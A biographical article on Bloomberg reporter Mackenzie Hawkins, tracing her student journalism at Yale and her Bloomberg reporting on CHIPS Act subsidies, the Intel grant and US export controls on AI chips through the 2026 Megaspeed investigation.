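# Mackenzie Hawkins: the career of a Bloomberg reporter on semiconductors and trade policy

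## Who Mackenzie Hawkins is and how she started in journalism

Mackenzie Hawkins is a Bloomberg News reporter who covers semiconductors and industrial policy, or government action to build up chosen industries. She graduated from Yale, where she ran the student newspaper for a year, and completed three internships before joining Bloomberg in 2022. There she covered the bond market and then economic policy before moving to the technology team for her current beat. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, announced the move.

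Most of that beat concerns how the US government pays companies to make chips in the United States and restricts which chips they may sell abroad. The Commerce Department runs both programmes.

The payments come from the CHIPS Act, which became law on 9 August 2022. *Sourcing Requirements and U.S. Technological Competitiveness*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the law's funding at $52.7 billion in subsidies, tax credits and related investments. A company first gets a preliminary award and later signs a binding agreement. The memory-chip maker Micron did both in 2024. The government first planned to give it $6.1 billion, as part of a package that Transport Topics put at up to $13.6 billion in grants and loans, and in December they agreed on a final subsidy of nearly $6.2 billion. Even after an award is signed, there can be some doubt about whether the next commerce secretary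 will honour it. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, the nominee, Howard Lutnick, would not promise to honour agreements he had not read, Hawkins reported in a story carried by Transport Topics.

Export controls are rules that forbid or limit the sale of certain goods and technology abroad. To make a sale that the rules would otherwise block, a company needs an export licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that sellers need a licence for advanced AI chips whenever the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is in another country, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). In November 2026 the department proposed a rule that would extend licensing to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese customers from remotely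 using data centres in those countries, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

Rules and signed awards are public documents, so a reader who doubts a story about one can check the document. Stories about decisions still being made often rely on unnamed sources, whom the reporter knows but identifies only by a phrase such as "familiar with the matter". The reader then has to trust that the reporter and her editors judged those sources well, and the plan the sources describe may change before anyone announces it.

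### Finding the right Mackenzie

Hawkins's byline appears as both "Mackenzie" and "MacKenzie". The Japan Times uses a lowercase k, as did her student newspaper, while Fortune uses a capital. The Japan Times and Fortune both publish Bloomberg stories under licence, so both spellings refer to the same person. Talking Biz News used "Mackenzie" when she began covering economic policy for Bloomberg and "MacKenzie" when she moved to chips. A search under one spelling may therefore miss some of her work, as may a search for only the stories she wrote alone, because her chip stories usually name several reporters.

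Hawkins is easy to confuse with Mackenzie Mays, another journalist. Mays is an investigative reporter at Bloomberg Law who concentrates on civil rights, and her earlier employers include Politico, the Los Angeles Times and the Fresno Bee, according to the National Press Foundation's *Mackenzie Mays*. She covered California education at Politico, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Mackenzie Mays*. Hawkins also worked on California news for Politico, and she interned at the Sacramento Bee. Mays won the 2025 Carolyn C. Mattingly Award for Mental Health Reporting.

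### Covering City Hall for the Yale Daily News

Hawkins earned a bachelor's degree in ethics, politics and economics at Yale, according to Roush (2022) in *Bloomberg hires Hawkins to cover the bond market*. Much of her early reporting appeared in the Yale Daily News, a student newspaper. She covered City Hall in New Haven, Connecticut, including the 2019 mayoral race and the first months of the pandemic, according to the Yale Daily News' *Mackenzie Hawkins*.

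The race set Toni Harp, the three-term mayor, against Justin Elicker, a former member of the Board of Alders (the city's legislature) whom Harp had beaten in 2013. Elicker won the Democratic primary in September by 7,198 votes to 5,150, according to CT Election History's *2019 Sep 10 :: Democratic Primary :: Mayor :: City/Town of New Haven*. Harp suspended her campaign two weeks later, which Hawkins covered for the Yale Daily News. Harp stayed on the November ballot as the Working Families Party's candidate, although the party had by then announced that it would not help her, CT Mirror (2019) reported. She re-entered the race in October. Hawkins also covered the rallies, the endorsements and a quarrel between the campaigns over their finances, as her Yale Daily News archive shows.

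Elicker won on 5 November by 12,296 votes to 5,037, according to CT Election History's *2019 Nov 5 :: Municipal Election :: Mayor :: City/Town of New Haven*. A few days later, Hawkins analysed the result ward by ward in the Yale Daily News. Elicker had carried 27 of the 30 wards and had raised his share of the vote in every one since the primary. In Ward 3, according to the official count, he lost the primary by 245 votes to 80 but won the general election by 179 to 166, although more people could vote in the general election. Hawkins concluded that he had connected with residents of all backgrounds. Ward totals are weak evidence for that because they do not show how any particular group voted. Emma Jones, who led an independent campaign for Harp, saw the result differently. She told Hawkins that it recalled the years before the civil rights movement, when, in Jones's view, white voters favoured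 white candidates. Elicker responded that his appointments would reflect the city's diversity.

In November 2019 she also reported that the coach of Yale's women's soccer team had left amid allegations of misconduct, which the coach denied through lawyers. Her archive at the Yale Daily News includes a follow-up on the University of New Haven's decision to hire an outside firm to investigate allegations against the same coach. By early 2020 she was covering city government again, with articles on Mayor Elicker's first budget, which combined a tax increase with spending cuts, and on his criticism of Yale at a press conference about the budget. Her archive for those months also includes coverage of a $125,000 state grant for vocational training and a $7,600 transfer towards the police chief's salary.

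In mid-March 2020, Hawkins wrote an account for the Yale Daily News of the first city and state measures against the pandemic, much of it drawn from official orders. She explained that Elicker's declaration of a state of emergency allowed New Haven to recover some of its spending from the federal government. She also described Governor Ned Lamont's executive orders one by one, including a 250-person limit on gatherings and looser rules for pharmacists who made hand sanitiser.

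That spring, she reported most extensively on where homeless people with COVID-19 could recover. On 18 March she reported in the Yale Daily News' *City rents hotel rooms, plans self-isolation site for homeless* (2020) that the city had rented 24 hotel rooms to reduce crowding in its shelters. It also planned an isolation site with up to 75 beds at a high school, for people who tested positive but did not need a hospital. The school is in the Hill, a low-income neighbourhood that already had 24 treatment centres, shelters and similar facilities. Nine local leaders gathered outside the school to object to the plan.

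Hawkins and a colleague, Meera Shoaib, reported the dispute for the Yale Daily News and explained why the mayor held to his choice. The federal government had designated the school a regional emergency shelter after Hurricane Irene in 2011, so the city could expect reimbursement for using it, which was a strong reason to prefer it to two other schools on the list. The reporters also included the view of an organiser who argued that constant police surveillance would make the place feel like a punishment. Hawkins's later work on chip subsidies also deals with how federal money, and the terms attached to it, shape decisions made elsewhere.

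By 8 April the plan had shrunk to 50 beds, a capacity the mayor called more manageable, Hawkins reported in the Yale Daily News' *Homeless self-isolation site ready for patients* (2020). She traced the delay to staffing. The city had put in its first 40 beds within a day of the announcement but did not train its first 19 volunteers until 2 April. The site was ready but had no patients yet. It opened in mid-April, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Yale vs Covid*, which credits a dozen specialists in medicine and homelessness with an 80-page plan for it. Hawkins's April article does not mention them.

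Nearly everything in these stories came from people she named or from meetings, memos and orders that others could check. Her later reporting on chips relies much more on anonymous sources.

### A year as editor in chief

The Yale Daily News next announced that it had elected Hawkins editor in chief and president for its 143rd year, as part of what it called the Managing Board of 2022. The 2022 appears to be a class year, as Hawkins was in Yale's class of 2022. It is not the year of her term, because the paper already listed her in the post on 10 November 2020.

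Her term ended in the last week of September 2021, when the Managing Board of 2023 took over under Rose Horowitch, according to that board's article in the Yale Daily News, *Announcing the Managing Board of 2023* (2021). Her start date is less certain. A small clue is that Phoebe Liu, a managing editor on Hawkins's board, still signed an article as a staff reporter in the Yale Daily News' *Week of Sept. 18* (2020). If the new board had not yet taken office, Hawkins started between then and early November 2020 and served for about a year.

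That year the editors worked over Zoom and printed the paper weekly instead of daily, with daily editions online. The board promised in the Yale Daily News to put the money it raised in the autumn towards stipends for staff on financial aid. It also appointed three editors to recruit new members and four former editors to write columns from the readers' point of view.

The board also changed who wrote the paper's unsigned editorials. The whole Managing Board had written them until then, but Hawkins and her colleagues handed the job to a separate Editorial Board. To better represent the paper's readers, they invited students from across Yale to apply, particularly those with no background in journalism. The first Editorial Board, announced on 10 November 2020, had sixteen members: Hawkins, the two opinion editors and thirteen other students. An editorial needed eleven votes, and any three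 members could publish a dissent. Because an editorial could run even if five members disagreed with it, these pieces are not good evidence of Hawkins's own views.

The arrangement outlasted her term in a smaller form. By October 2022 the Editorial Board had ten members and needed six votes, according to the Yale Daily News' *Editorial announcing the 2023-2024 editorial board* (2022). A later Managing Board voted to dissolve it. Members of the Editorial Board objected in the Yale Daily News. They wrote that the case against them rested on anonymity, since the paper's policy required individuals to sign their opinions, and replied that the paper had published the members' names every year.

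### Politico, the Sacramento Bee and Bloomberg

While she was editor, Hawkins also worked on *California Playbook*, Politico's newsletter on the state's politics. Carla Marinucci had launched it in 2015 after years as a political writer in San Francisco, according to PPIC's *Carla Marinucci*. Hawkins's name appears in copies that a blog reposted, dated between 18 November 2020 and 15 January 2021, but she may have worked on the newsletter for longer.

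The November issue of *California Playbook* (Marinucci, White and colleagues, 2020) opened with the uproar over Governor Gavin Newsom's dinner at the French Laundry restaurant during the pandemic. A month later, Marinucci, White and colleagues (2020) examined why a sixth attempt to recall Newsom might gain traction after five failures. The January issue (Marinucci, White and Hawkins, 2021) led with Alex Padilla's preparations to enter the US Senate. The newsletter credits its writers together, so it is unclear which items Hawkins wrote.

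Hawkins also interned at the Sacramento Bee, the daily newspaper of California's capital. In 2021 she covered Congress in Washington as a Bloomberg intern. Bloomberg hired her the following year, at first to write about the bond market.

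## From municipal bonds to chip subsidies at Bloomberg

Hawkins held three posts at Bloomberg in under two years. In July 2022, Roush announced that Hawkins was joining the municipal finance team to cover the market for municipal bonds, which states, cities and other public bodies sell to borrow money. She later moved to covering economic policy in Congress and the Biden administration. *Hawkins to cover semiconductors for Bloomberg* (Roush, 2024) announced her move to the technology team on 26 March 2024.

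Hawkins moved from covering bonds to economic policy, according to an undated notice from Talking Biz News. The March 2024 notice reads as if she had covered both at once because it repeats wording from the earlier ones. She had probably moved by early 2023. That January, Fortune carried her story on a Federal Reserve study of whether inflation could fall without high unemployment, and by March she was writing about tax negotiations between Washington and Taiwan.

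Her work on municipal bonds is harder to trace. Fortune's list of her stories has none between August 2021, when she was a Bloomberg intern, and January 2023. Fortune republishes only some of Bloomberg's work, so she may have written others in those months.

Her economic policy stories covered many subjects. In March 2023 The Japan Times carried her report that long COVID might explain a surge in the number of women with disabilities. Later that month she reported that Taiwanese officials were pushing for a deal to stop income being taxed twice. The United States could not sign a tax treaty with Taiwan for fear of angering Beijing. In October she covered the removal of Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the House of Representatives after hardliners in his party revolted over his compromise with Democrats to avoid a government shutdown.

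She was also writing about chips well before she joined the technology team. In August 2023 Fortune carried her story that American semiconductor firms took twice as long to hire as other employers, an obstacle to the CHIPS Act. Fortune lists seven of her stories from late January to early March 2024, and five were about chips, including two on export controls. The March notice therefore mostly made official a change that had already happened.

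In the first of those five stories, King and Hawkins (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the government aimed to announce major chip grants by the end of March, with Intel among the recipients. The timing was close, as Intel's preliminary award came on 20 March and TSMC's on 8 April. (TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes chips that other companies design.) In February Hawkins and Yoolim Lee reported that Indiana was poised to win a $15 billion plant from the South Korean company SK Hynix. The plant would do packaging, which means enclosing and connecting finished chips. Later that month Hawkins reported that the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had said Intel, TSMC and Samsung wanted twice the money available.

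### Reporting the CHIPS Act awards

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for grants and $75 billion for loans and loan guarantees, and created a 25% tax credit. A preliminary award does not bind the company or the Commerce Department. After making one, the department examines the company's plans and finances and negotiates a contract with it. Once the contract is signed, the company receives the grant in instalments as it meets agreed targets. A company reported to have "won" a grant may therefore wait years for the money or never receive it.

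Transport Topics, a trade publication, republished many of Hawkins's award stories. She wrote several of them with Ian King, who also covered Intel with her.

| Date republished | Company | Byline | Amount reported | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2024 | Micron | Hawkins and King | $6.1 billion in grants, up to $7.5 billion in loans | Preliminary |
| 16 August 2024 | Texas Instruments | Hawkins | $1.6 billion in grants, $3 billion in loans | Preliminary |
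| 15 October 2024 | Wolfspeed | Hawkins and King | $750 million in grants | Preliminary |
| 18 November 2024 | TSMC | Hawkins and King | $6.6 billion in grants, up to $5 billion in loans | Final |
| 10 December 2024 | Micron | Hawkins | Nearly $6.2 billion in subsidies | Final |

The Wolfspeed story shows why the stage of a grant matters. Wolfspeed makes chips used mainly in electric vehicles. The total in Bloomberg's *EV Chipmaker Wolfspeed Wins $1.5 Billion Financing* (2024) combined a proposed $750 million government grant with $750 million from investors led by Apollo Global Management. Wolfspeed (2024) gave the same two figures and called the grant "proposed", and Hawkins and King wrote in their article that the company was "in line to win" it. They also explained that Wolfspeed needed the money because it had last made an annual profit a decade earlier and production problems at its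 silicon carbide plant were leaving its newer chip factory in New York short of material.

TSMC's award was the first major one to become binding. It supported three factories near Phoenix, Arizona, on which the company planned to spend more than $65 billion. Bloomberg's *Biden Administration Finalizes TSMC's CHIPS Act Award* (2024) gave the first payment as at least $1 billion, due before the end of the year because TSMC had already met some of its targets. The amounts match those in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*, although the department described the grant as "up to" $6.6 billion.

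In August, on the law's second anniversary, Hawkins had reported that officials had nearly finished dividing up the $39 billion. But according to the department's announcement, it had made final awards of only about $6.72 billion by mid-November, all but roughly $120 million of it to TSMC.

A few weeks before the TSMC award, Hawkins had reported on the yield of the company's first Arizona plant, which is the share of chips from a production run that work. The headline in Fortune on 24 October 2024 put Arizona's yields above Taiwan's. In November, the Commerce Department described early yields as "on par with similar factories in Taiwan". The two accounts may refer to different periods or different factories, but the department's more cautious wording is safer to rely on because the department had good reason to present the plant favourably.

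In June 2024 Hawkins reported that lawmakers wanted to stop companies from using Chinese-made equipment in factories that received CHIPS Act funds. In October she covered the final rules for the 25% tax credit, which the administration extended to makers of the wafers used for chips and solar panels.

Within days of Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024, Hawkins reported that the Biden administration was racing to complete agreements with companies before Trump took office. She and King reported in their TSMC story that companies had little fear that the law would disappear, but that Intel, Samsung and Micron wanted to avoid renegotiating with a new administration. Officials denied that they were rushing.

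Even the signed awards remained in some doubt after Lutnick's confirmation hearing in January 2025. Transport Topics quoted him as saying of them, "I can't say that I can honor something I haven't read."

### The Intel grant, from proposal to government stake

Intel's award was the largest under the CHIPS Act, and it changed at almost every stage. In March 2024 the company and the Commerce Department signed preliminary terms, which Intel (2024) described as non-binding, for up to $8.5 billion in grants and up to $11 billion in loans. President Joe Biden travelled to Arizona to announce the package, which was to support factories there and in New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon.

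By then, a dispute over a military project had begun to affect the CHIPS Act budget. The project, Secure Enclave, was meant to produce advanced chips for defence and intelligence use. The Pentagon had agreed to pay $2.5 billion of the project's $3.5 billion cost but withdrew in February 2024. Congress then told the Commerce Department to cover the full amount from CHIPS Act grants. To find the money, the department cancelled a planned research programme and rejected Applied Materials' application for funding towards a $4 billion project in Silicon Valley.

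Intel reported a surprise loss on 1 August and was cutting about 15,000 jobs. On 4 September Hawkins (2024) reported in *Biden-Harris' Dream of US Chip Renaissance in Doubt as Intel Struggles* that the company had still received no money. Unnamed sources told her that Intel thought the government was moving too slowly, and that the company had resisted giving officials some of the information they wanted in order to judge whether its manufacturing plans were realistic.

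The public statements were more optimistic. Intel told Hawkins that it was making "significant progress" and expected to finalise the agreement soon. Mike Schmidt, who ran the department's chips office, had told Bloomberg in early August that Intel felt comfortable with its American expansion plans. Alongside these assurances, Hawkins reported that an Intel factory in Arizona where President Barack Obama gave a speech in 2012 was due to open in 2013 but did not become fully operational until 2020.

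She also looked at whether Intel would have enough customers. Raimondo had encouraged the chip designers Nvidia and AMD to consider using Intel's planned Ohio factory, but neither planned to do so, according to people familiar with the matter. This mattered for the grant because Intel's practice was to put up factory buildings first and install the more expensive equipment only when there was clear demand.

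Nine days later, Hawkins and King (2024) reported in *Intel reaches deal to make chips for US military* that, according to unnamed sources, Intel had reached a binding agreement worth up to $3.5 billion for Secure Enclave. The sources expected an announcement as early as the following week. It came that Monday, but Intel put the award at up to $3 billion.

The two September stories differed on how Secure Enclave would affect Intel's main grant. On 4 September Hawkins reported that the department had folded part of the project's cost into the $8.5 billion, though her sources stressed that nothing was settled. On 13 September she and King reported that officials had planned this at one point but had decided to keep the two awards entirely separate.

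The military project did eventually reduce the main grant. On 26 November the department agreed to pay Intel up to $7.865 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel* (2024). That was $635 million less than it had proposed in March. Intel attributed the cut to Congress's requirement that CHIPS Act money pay for Secure Enclave.

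A senior administration official gave Semafor the same reason and denied that Intel's financial troubles were behind the cut, but acknowledged that "ongoing economic and market developments" had come up during the department's review. Both Intel and the administration had an interest in playing down the company's problems. But Hawkins had reported the link between Secure Enclave and the main grant almost three months earlier, before there was a cut to explain. That makes the official reason more believable, although Intel's finances may still have contributed. Intel also turned down the $11 billion in loans.

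The November contract settled the matter only briefly. In August 2025 the Trump administration was considering using CHIPS Act funds to buy part of Intel, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2025). A week later, the administration and Intel agreed that the government would receive 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). That works out at about $20.50 a share.

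The government had already awarded Intel the $8.9 billion but had not yet paid it. According to ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025), $5.7 billion came from the main grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave. Intel had already received another $2.2 billion, which together with the $5.7 billion matches the $7.9 billion grant agreed in November 2024. Intel would therefore get roughly the amount in its contract, but it had to give up shares for most of it.

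It is unclear whether Hawkins reported on the stake. Fortune attributed the early report to Bloomberg without naming a reporter. Fortune's list of her republished stories runs to November 2025 and includes none about the deal, but she may have covered it in stories Fortune did not republish.

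## Reporting on export controls and US–China technology competition

Hawkins was writing about export controls months before she joined the technology team. In October 2023 The Japan Times carried her report that the Biden administration planned to tighten its limits on chip sales to China to stop American chipmakers from getting around them. In December she reported that the government would survey more than 100 companies about their use of legacy chips, which are older but still common in ordinary products. The next month she and Courtney Rozen covered a proposal to make cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft report foreign customers developing AI on their systems. Renting computing power lets a Chinese company use American chips without importing any, and by 2026 this had become a central problem for US officials.

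Several of her best-known stories from 2024 concern the Chinese technology company Huawei. In 2023 Huawei had released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, and people in China hailed it as a leap for the country's industry. On 7 March 2024 Fortune carried a report by Cagan Koc and Hawkins that SMIC had used American equipment to make the processor. This was awkward for the US government, whose export controls were supposed to prevent such a chip, but it also suggested that Chinese chipmakers still needed foreign tools. In April Hawkins and Alicia Diaz reported the commerce secretary's response that the chip was "years behind what we have".

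Later stories covered the government's attempts to close the gap. In March Hawkins reported that officials were considering sanctions on a network of Chinese chip companies linked to Huawei. In May the government revoked licences that had allowed Qualcomm and Intel to sell chips to Huawei. By October, lawmakers wanted to stop Huawei's suppliers from buying American chipmaking equipment.

Fortune republished many of her stories about specific measures, some of which had already been decided when she reported them, while others were only planned or requested.

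| Date in Fortune | Co-authors | Measure | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2024 | Jane Lanhee Lee | Sale to China of an AI chip that AMD had deliberately weakened | Officials considered the chip still too powerful |
| 2 April 2024 | Sam Kim | South Korean controls on chip exports to China, modelled on the US ones | US request |
| 8 May 2024 | Erik Wasson | Loss of Qualcomm's and Intel's licences to supply Huawei | Decided |
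| 5 September 2024 | None | Worldwide controls on exports of quantum computing technology | Decided |
| 27 November 2024 | None | Further curbs on chip sales to China | In preparation |
| 9 January 2025 | Jenny Leonard | New limits on AI chip exports, later known as the AI diffusion rule | In preparation |
| 24 February 2025 | Cagan Koc, Jenny Leonard | Tougher versions of Biden's chip controls | Under discussion |
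| 13 May 2025 | Jenny Leonard, Ben Bartenstein | Sale of more than a million Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates | Under discussion |
| 3 September 2025 | Heesu Lee | End of a waiver for TSMC's shipments of chipmaking supplies to China | Decided |

Like South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan were under pressure. In March 2024 Hawkins reported that Washington was urging the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers had bought before limits on their sale took effect. These machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing can weaken even a fully equipped factory. In September, with Jenny Leonard and Takashi Mochizuki, she reported that China had threatened to retaliate if Japan restricted sales of chipmaking tools. One fear was that China would cut off minerals that Japanese carmakers need.

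On 1 August 2024, The Japan Times carried Hawkins's report that the US government was considering limits on China's access to the memory chips used for AI, along with sanctions on more than 120 Chinese firms. She reported that an announcement was likely as early as late August. In late November, she reported that the curbs, which were still being prepared, stopped short of early proposals. The Commerce Department released them on 2 December. They included the memory chip limits and added 140 names to the Entity List, which identifies foreign organisations that need an export licence to receive certain American goods. The package largely matched her August report but came about three months later than she had suggested was likely.

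### The AI diffusion rule

On 9 January 2025, eleven days before President Biden left office, Fortune carried Hawkins and Leonard's report that he planned another round of limits on Nvidia's exports. The administration released the AI diffusion rule four days later. The rule let close allies import AI chips with few restrictions, barred countries such as China and Russia from importing them, and capped how much computing power most other countries could buy.

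*Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Nvidia attacked the rule the same day and quickly praised Trump. At the end of the month, Hawkins, Stephanie Lai and Josh Wingrove covered a White House meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but two days before the deadline the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. That same day, Fortune carried the report that the United States might let the UAE, one of the countries subject to a cap, buy more than a million of Nvidia's leading chips.

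In July officials were still planning to formally repeal the rule they had declined to enforce, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025). The department had promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" to replace Biden's approach but had given few details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data centre and the cloud service that used it.

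By March 2026 the department had drafted rules that would require American permission to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The rules would cover more countries than Biden's rule, which the administration had abandoned. Officials could still change the draft substantially or drop it.

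The January 2025 report was correct, since the rule did appear, but a later reader who missed the news from May could easily think the caps had taken effect.

### Malaysia, Thailand and the November 2026 rule

On 3 March 2025, Fortune published a story by Gao Yuan and Hawkins about a Singapore investigation into possible fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors there charged three men with deceiving customers about where AI servers would end up. The servers, which may have contained advanced Nvidia chips, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Nvidia was not under investigation, and no one had accused it of wrongdoing.

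The case helps explain Bloomberg's report in July that the Trump administration planned to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Free Malaysia Today republished the story without a reporter's name, so it is unclear whether Hawkins wrote it. Unnamed sources described a draft Commerce Department rule meant to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through intermediaries in the two countries, and said it could still change.

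The draft included two concessions to business. For a few months, companies headquartered in the United States or a few dozen friendly countries could keep shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence. Other exemptions would protect supply chains, because many chip companies send their products to Southeast Asia for packaging. The draft did not settle what security conditions should apply to American chips in foreign data centres.

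Nvidia declined to comment, though Huang had earlier said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. Thailand had told Bloomberg that it was waiting for details. Malaysia had promised to examine chip imports closely, and its trade ministry had called for clear and consistent policies.

Sixteen months later the Commerce Department announced its licensing measure for Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries. The Wall Street Journal account quoted by Political Wire referred to a rule the department had "issued", but also called it a "proposed rule" and described what it "would" do, so the department had probably issued a proposal that was not yet in force. Since the measure would add Malaysia and Thailand to the list of restricted countries, the 2025 plan had evidently not taken effect by then.

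The purpose also changed, as the 2025 draft targeted the smuggling of chips into China, while the 2026 rule mainly targeted remote use of chips that stay abroad. Existing rules dealt with only part of that problem. The licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 had applied since 2023, as Quartz (2026) reported, but it depends on who owns the buyer. A Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could fall outside it and still rent computing power to customers in China. A requirement based on the chips' destination would cover that company.

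The July 2025 report was right that the US government wanted controls on Malaysia and Thailand, but the draft it described differed from the measure that eventually appeared.

### Nvidia's H200 and China

In February 2025 Hawkins, Koc and Leonard reported that Trump's team wanted to toughen Biden's controls on China. By November the administration was considering a major exception. On 1 November Fortune carried a story by Hawkins and Josh Xiao reporting that Huang still hoped to sell Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced line, in China. Three weeks later the discussion had turned to the H200, a powerful chip from the previous generation.

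US officials were in early talks about allowing H200 sales to China, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Team Floats Idea of Selling Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025). The sources stressed that no final decision had been made and that the idea might never go further. It is unconfirmed whether Hawkins was among the reporters. Lutnick supported the central claim three days later, telling Bloomberg TV that Trump was weighing sales of advanced chips to China and would make the decision himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025).

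Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge. Bloomberg had reported early on the talks, but according to Albergotti (2025) in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, Semafor was the first to report the decision.

After the announcement, Nvidia still needed licences to ship the chips, and until January the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal. Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that the bureau published a final rule on 13 January 2026 replacing this presumption with case-by-case review. Roy also cited a remark by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200.

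Six weeks later, David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had still not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Nvidia had received its first H200 licence by mid-March. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats on committees that oversee export controls, reviewed it and warned that it could harm national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). Disclosure rules prevented them from giving details. Nvidia received licences for limited quantities but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*, which attributed this to restrictions by both governments.

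The talks reported in November 2025 led to a change in US policy, but sales did not follow quickly, partly because the Chinese government also had a say.

### Megaspeed and Hawkins's 2026 reporting

Hawkins's most recent known story, published by Bloomberg on 9 November 2026, was about Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US authorities were investigating whether some of them had reached China.

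An earlier Bloomberg report, whose authors are unconfirmed, described a US investigation into Megaspeed's ownership and possible smuggling. It also described imports of Nvidia equipment worth thousands of times the company's cash on hand. The Thai news outlet Thairath reported that Megaspeed denied all the allegations.

By November 2026 the company was also part of a scandal at Nvidia. Huang had admitted an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and Nvidia's board had opened an independent investigation. China denied the espionage claims. Huang later told lawmakers that he did not believe he had shared sensitive information with her.

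Hawkins used Malaysian trade records to test Nvidia's account of its dealings with Megaspeed. Nvidia said it had banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records showed Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia, in figures it gave US officials, had undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners by 50,000.

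Other reporters can check the trade records, but an import into Malaysia does not show that a chip went on to China. It also does not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, since the chips could have come from another seller. Nvidia's spokesman said the Commerce Department had allowed the company to send parts and replacements after June 2025, but that does not easily explain $787 million of new chips.

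In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. It also said it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no. That answer is compatible with a ban in June if Nvidia had asked before then or had stopped selling by its own choice. The claim about the inventory checks is harder to defend. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of the eight denied having any of Megaspeed's equipment. The company would not comment on the contradiction.

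By 17 November the US government had confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, led by the Justice Department, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The authorities also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, which supports Nvidia's date but does not explain the November imports.

The Commerce Department then added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List, but the restrictions may leave a loophole for less powerful chips (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Hawkins's story was not the only cause of these steps, because the investigation began before she published it and the scandal at Nvidia had put pressure on the administration.

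At the end of November, Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that advanced chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

Bloomberg was also first to report that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia, as Reuters acknowledged in *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, published in The Jerusalem Post. A source told Reuters that prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness, not a target. The subpoenas concerned Megaspeed and the alleged diversion of servers made by Super Micro Computer, which said Megaspeed had never been its customer. It is not clear who wrote Bloomberg's story, so Hawkins's latest confirmed byline is still from 9 November 2026.
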